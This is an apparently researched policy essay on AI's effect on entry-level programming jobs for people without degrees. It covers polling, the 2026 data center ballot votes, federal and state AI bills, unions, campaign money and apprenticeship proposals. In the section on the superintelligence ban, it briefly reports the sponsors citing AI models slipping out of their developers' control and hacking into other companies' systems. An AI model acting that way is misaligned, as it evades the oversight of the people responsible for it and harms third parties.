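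The people without degrees whom AI has kept out of programming are too small a group for ordinary polls. If there have been 50,000 of them over five years, as in the earlier illustration, they are about one in 5,300 American adults. A national poll of 5,000 people would include roughly one of them.

The closest available evidence is only suggestive. Battiston and colleagues found that the political statements they tested moved most people toward the middle but increased polarization among those not in work, education or training. Excluded people might therefore respond more sharply to a campaign about AI. But those not in work, education or training were one of many subgroups the study examined, and they include people who left work because of illness or to care for relatives.

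Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports a poll of about 2,500 working-class voters, which the campaign group Working Families Power commissioned. Seventy-three percent worried that AI would cause job losses, and 62% worried that it would affect them or people close to them. Most of these voters have probably never considered programming, and the poll does not compare them with better-off voters.

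The enrollment lists that could help researchers follow careers could also supply people to survey. If a survey reached 2,000 former bootcamp students and 27% had no bachelor's degree, as in Course Report's data, it would include about 540 people without one. If half of them had found programming jobs, the survey could detect a difference of eight or nine points in support for AI regulation between those who found jobs and those who didn't, but not a much smaller one.

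Such a survey would have to ask separately about the speed of AI development, help for workers and safety rules, and ask whom people blame before it mentions AI. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered for June 2026, separates redistribution from AI regulation. It shows people different videos and information, then measures their views on each policy area and their expectations about the labor market. With enough former bootcamp students in the sample, the same design could test whether learning that AI closed their route into coding jobs makes them want AI regulated or only makes them want compensation.

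## What has happened in politics: bills, ballots and campaigns

American politicians spent much of 2026 proposing ways to tax AI companies, count AI layoffs or ban the most powerful systems. In November, voters in 10 states decided dozens of local measures on data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. Some of the bills concern jobs, but few would help people who can't get a first job.

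### The data center votes

Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 local measures on the November 3 ballot, and supporters of restricting data centers won 46. CNBC counted 41, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), perhaps because Lundry included nine whose wording never mentioned data centers. Of the roughly 260,000 votes cast on the 47 measures, 73% favored restrictions. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council had rezoned 546 acres for data centers. Voters overturned the decision by about 80%, although the developer's deal had reportedly already fallen through.

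Voters' reasons for opposing data centers had little to do with careers. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), a report for the news site Capital B, emphasizes utility bills and pollution. Lundry cites a poll of 1,952 registered voters, paid for by OpenAI, that asked what worried people about data centers. Higher electricity bills came first at 23%, followed by harms from AI and strain on the power grid at 15% each, and water use at 13%. Some people who chose AI harms may have been thinking of jobs, but even if all of them were, more people chose electricity bills.

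The same poll shows how a question's wording can exaggerate the issue's importance. Pollsters asked half the sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". They first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. Just 3% of voters named data centers as their most important issue.

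Candidates who opposed data centers still did well. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after running ads that called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". Husted had also co-sponsored a bipartisan bill on AI and the workforce, but the ads focused on data centers. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after promising to halt new data center approvals. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that the state's new senator, James Talarico, wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centers that is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. Data centers probably didn't decide these races, since far more voters in NBC's exit poll cared about corruption and the cost of living.

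Support varied with the kind of measure. Bans on data centers of any size averaged 78% support, while five measures that only set up a procedure, such as a public vote on large developments, averaged 51%. Harwood, North Dakota, rejected independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects by about three to one. Most safety rules for advanced AI are also procedures, such as testing a model before release. Five small local votes are weak evidence, but they suggest that anger at a data center doesn't easily become support for a review process.

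### Bans on superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could disempower humanity, and would pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

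Senator Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, justified the bill by citing companies losing control of their models, models hacking into other companies' systems, and the danger of new bioweapons. The announcement doesn't mention jobs. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), but it had little chance in a Republican Congress.

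In November Casar suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, and thought it might win Republican support. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the larger bill. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the larger bill never defines the term. The bill bans any system with one of six listed traits, including the ability to automate AI research, and its sponsors have said today's models can already do that. A narrower bill would need a better definition to avoid the same problem.

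Representative Ro Khanna of California also wants a temporary ban on recursive AI. He cites extinction risk, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

Representative Greg Casar campaigns on jobs through a different bill, which he proposed with Representative Valerie Foushee. It would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. His office presented the tax as protection against mass unemployment. Casar told an interviewer that AI companies were trying to get rid of "a huge number of people's jobs", Common Dreams reported.

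### Bills about jobs

The table compares the main federal proposals by the reason their sponsors gave.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | What it would do | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI | Loss of control |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Sanders (I), Ocasio-Cortez (D) | Halt new data centers until safeguards exist | Several, including electricity bills and surveillance |
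| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Hawley (R), Warner (D) | Make employers report AI layoffs | Job losses |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Banks (R), Hickenlooper (D) | Improve labor data, disclose AI's part in mass layoffs | Changing skills and jobs |
| Token tax | Casar (D), Foushee (D) | Tax large AI companies | Mass unemployment |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Kelly (D) | Tax AI companies to pay for training and a safety net | Displaced workers |
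| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Wyden (D) | Extend unemployment benefits to more people, for longer | Fear of AI job losses |
| WAGES Act | Young (R) | Subsidize apprentices' and mentors' wages | Unfilled jobs |

*How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI policy research group GovAI, counts six bills on the subject between March 2025 and March 2026. They mainly concern collecting data and supporting training. GovAI doubts that employers can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, or that training pilots could grow quickly enough if AI's effects came fast.

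Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that under the unemployment bill, benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now. Unemployment insurance normally requires recent earnings, so people who have never been hired usually can't claim it. The bill would cover more kinds of workers, but how much it helps beginners depends on whether those include people looking for a first job.

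States have gone further than Congress on reporting layoffs. The federal WARN Act and similar state laws require large employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs. From July 2027, a California law sponsored by the state's labor federation will also require employers to say if AI is responsible. A similar requirement in Connecticut took effect in October 2026. New York added a question about AI to its notice form in 2025, and no employer cited AI in the following year, according to Giella (2026), *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*.

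Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas attributes 142,393 of the job cuts announced in the first 11 months of 2026 to AI, or 21% of the total. Employers may be more willing to blame AI in public than on a government form. An employment lawyer told Giella that the form won't mean much without clear guidance on what counts.

Even an accurate form would miss most of the problem at entry level. A company that hires fewer junior developers without laying anyone off, as in the payroll and Copilot studies, has nothing to report. Representative Sara Jacobs, who sponsors the House version of the Clarity Act, expects it to produce data on hiring as well as layoffs. In New York, state legislators and labor leaders called on the governor to sign the AI Labor Information Act. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*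 (2026) describes the act as requiring private employers to report how AI affects the state's workforce, which could also cover unfilled junior jobs.

### A Senate hearing and an economists' letter

Beginners got more attention at a Senate subcommittee hearing on July 29, 2026. Jim Banks, the Republican chair, and John Hickenlooper, the senior Democrat, used the hearing to promote their PREPARE Act. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that the witnesses mostly played down mass unemployment. Ken Clark, who runs a workforce group in Indianapolis, said the greatest long-term risk was to the career paths through which people gain experience. Heck made a similar argument about jobs that survive but teach workers less.

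Liya Palagashvili, of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, was more cautious in her written testimony. She accepted that workers aged 22 to 25 were having more trouble entering occupations exposed to AI, but said that studies had not yet established AI as the main cause. She asked Congress to add occupations to the wage records that employers already file. Researchers could then count new programmers in government data, though they would still need data on workers' education to see who had no degree.

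Two weeks earlier, more than 200 economists and AI researchers had released a statement called *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Its four organizers included Erik Brynjolfsson, whose payroll study found the fall in young workers' employment. Sixteen Nobel laureates signed it, as did the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see*.

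The 88-word statement warns of "large-scale job displacement", in a passage that the Associated Press quotes, and calls for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI toward complementing people (MIT Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). It doesn't mention entry-level jobs or endorse any law. That probably helped it attract both critics of the AI companies and people who work for them, but it also means a legislator can cite the statement in support of almost any bill.

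### Unions, campaign money and visas

Unions have mostly sought protection for people who already have jobs. When California's governor signed four bills on AI at work, the state's labor federation said the bills would ensure human control, limit surveillance and put workers first. The Economic Policy Institute published a statement to Congress in which forty organizations raised concerns about privacy, families' economic stability and employers' power over workers. These demands resemble the settlement New York's printers won, which protected union members but ended apprenticeships.

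Senator Mark Kelly's bill offers more to newcomers, and the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers support it. In *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), his office also quotes Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, who praises the bill for helping workers "from those just starting out to those displaced mid-career".

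Campaign money has gone mainly to the fight over regulating AI companies. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates), started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposed Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who sponsored an AI safety law and then ran for Congress. StationLM's *The Ezra Klein Show*, a machine-written podcast summary, names OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as a major donor and says that the group attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company involved in deportations. If so, the group campaigned against a supporter of AI regulation on an issue other than AI or jobs. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

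Software workers angry about hiring also have an older target in the H-1B visa, which lets American employers hire foreign professionals, most of them in computing, for jobs that normally require a bachelor's degree. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new applications for workers outside the country. He justified this limit on immigration by blaming employers who laid off Americans while hiring visa holders, and by pointing to high unemployment among recent computing graduates.

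This is the kind of misdirected blame that Ladreit found in an experiment among people who had lost work to robots or foreign competition. The complaint may be partly justified, since visa holders and graduates can compete for the same jobs. The policy offers less to people without degrees, because employers usually want a degree for the jobs it might free up.

### How discontent could affect AI governance

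Discontent over careers could add voters to a broad coalition for regulation. AI already divides the parties less than most issues do. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who sponsors the Clarity Act, has also pressed for a vote on a separate AI bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. Sanders attended a conference on AI with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. People who want different things can support the same law. The data center moratorium, for example, would make construction wait for rules on AI safety, job displacement and electricity costs, according to Converge Digest's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill Seeking Moratorium on AI Data Centers*.

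But a broad bill can also attract opponents. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined safety rules for the most advanced models with provisions on layoffs and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026). Groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed it, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports. The override was the most disputed part, so a combined bill without it might do better.

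Concern about jobs might instead draw attention away from safety rules. Legislators have limited time, and a payment to workers is easier to explain to voters than a test for dangerous capabilities. Before introducing his bill, Kelly published a plan for AI companies to pay for an AI Horizon Fund that would support apprenticeships and displaced workers. Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI* described this as a move away from regulating how companies develop models. AI companies have also found bills about workers easier to support than limits on their products. Google has endorsed several bills that would expand worker training.

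The evidence from 2026 is mostly against this. Sanders and Casar introduced their ban after Kelly published his plan, and Casar also sponsors a jobs tax. Sanders has proposed taxing the stock of the largest AI companies to create a public fund. For these politicians, the two kinds of policy seem to go together. The Reason Foundation generally opposes heavy regulation, so it had some reason to welcome a shift. Congress has passed neither kind of bill, however, and there will be better evidence if sponsors have to give up one to pass the other.

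People whom employers rejected for lacking a degree might also distrust an agency run by experts with degrees. Sanders and Casar want a board of AI experts to advise their new department, and some of the bill's best-known supporters work at the companies it would regulate. Wilmington's voters overruled their council, and in the poll OpenAI paid for, 28% of voters said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23% cited data centers themselves.

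Yet those voters overruled the council to get a stricter outcome. Distrust of officials may lead people to prefer a simple ban to rules that leave decisions to a regulator. Sanders appeals to that distrust when he attacks "Big Tech oligarchs", but he still proposes an expert agency. In the seven-country survey *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, trust in government made no difference to support for regulation. None of this evidence is specifically about people shut out of jobs because they lack credentials, so the effect is possible but unproven.

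### Is the group too small to matter?

Discontent among people shut out of programming may have little effect because there are too few of them. The roughly 290,000 software developers without bachelor's degrees would make up 0.2% of the 150 million people who vote in a presidential election. That is about 670 in each of the 435 congressional districts if they were spread evenly. Those developers did get into the field, and the earlier illustration of 50,000 people kept out over five years comes to about 115 per district.

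Nearly 11 million workers without degrees hold exposed gateway jobs, more than 35 times the number of those developers. They would make up about 7% of presidential voters, or some 25,000 per district, and they are concentrated in certain cities. Many may keep their jobs, so the total is an upper limit on the number AI will harm. But if AI did close off many clerical jobs, a politician would have good reason to campaign on it.

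The 47 data center measures got national attention with only about 260,000 votes, fewer than the number of developers without degrees. Those voters lived near a particular project and could vote to stop it. People who can't get a programming job live all over the country, often don't know one another, and have no single decision to vote against. They would probably need a larger organization, such as a union of office workers, to take up their case.

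### Proposals for entry-level work

Several proposals aim directly to help people get a first job. The WAGES Act, from Senator Todd Young of Indiana, would give employers a payroll tax credit toward the wages of apprentices and the people who train them. The credit is refundable, so a company could receive all of it even if it owed less than that in tax. Senator Todd Young's office (2026) justified the credit by pointing to the trouble growing industries have filling jobs. The subsidy could also make up for junior work that AI has taken over.

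In the earlier invented example, a software firm whose AI agent writes the routine code gains $30,000 a year from a junior developer who costs $70,000, so it would need $40,000 more to hire one. A credit for half the junior's cost and half of the $20,000 of mentoring would be worth $45,000, enough for the firm to hire, but a credit for a quarter of each would be worth only $22,500. Whatever the rate, the government would also be paying for apprentices whom other employers would have hired anyway.

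JFF, a non-profit that works on education and employment, proposes making permanent a federal grant program that prepares young people for apprenticeships, and in *A Future That Works* it supports a tax credit for training. Hickenlooper is working on a bill for regional partnerships that would offer credentials and apprenticeships using AI. Tax credits for training current staff are more common. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan AI Workforce Training Act* (2026), from Representative Josh Gottheimer's office, describes one such bill, by Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler. These credits would do little for someone no employer has hired.

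Public employers can also hire people without degrees. The federal government has been removing unnecessary degree requirements since 2020, and most states have since made similar commitments. Opportunity@Work supports two bills that would go further. According to Heck, the Federal Jobs for STARs Act would establish skills-based hiring in federal employment, and the Skills-Based Federal Contracting Act would extend it to federal contractors.

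Heck lists the states' commitments but not how many people they hired as a result. Dropping degree requirements changed hiring only slightly at the large private firms that Sigelman and colleagues studied. Governments might do better because they often use formal exams and scoring rules, which leave managers less room to fall back on a degree. But governments employ far fewer programmers than private companies do.

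The best evidence that a structured first job can work comes from Year Up, a program for people aged 18 to 24 who have finished high school but have no degree. Participants take about six months of classes, many of them in IT, and then spend six months as interns at large companies. Researchers assigned applicants by lottery in 2013 and 2014, which gave them a comparison group that the bootcamp surveys lacked. Applicants who won a place later earned roughly $7,000 to $8,000 a year more than those who didn't, and the gain lasted for years.

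Year Up chose applicants it considered motivated, and most of its interns did support or office work, not programming. The trial also took place before AI could do much of what an intern does. The program depends on companies to take interns and help pay for their training. A subsidy like the one in the WAGES Act might keep those companies involved, but nobody has tested this for junior programming jobs.
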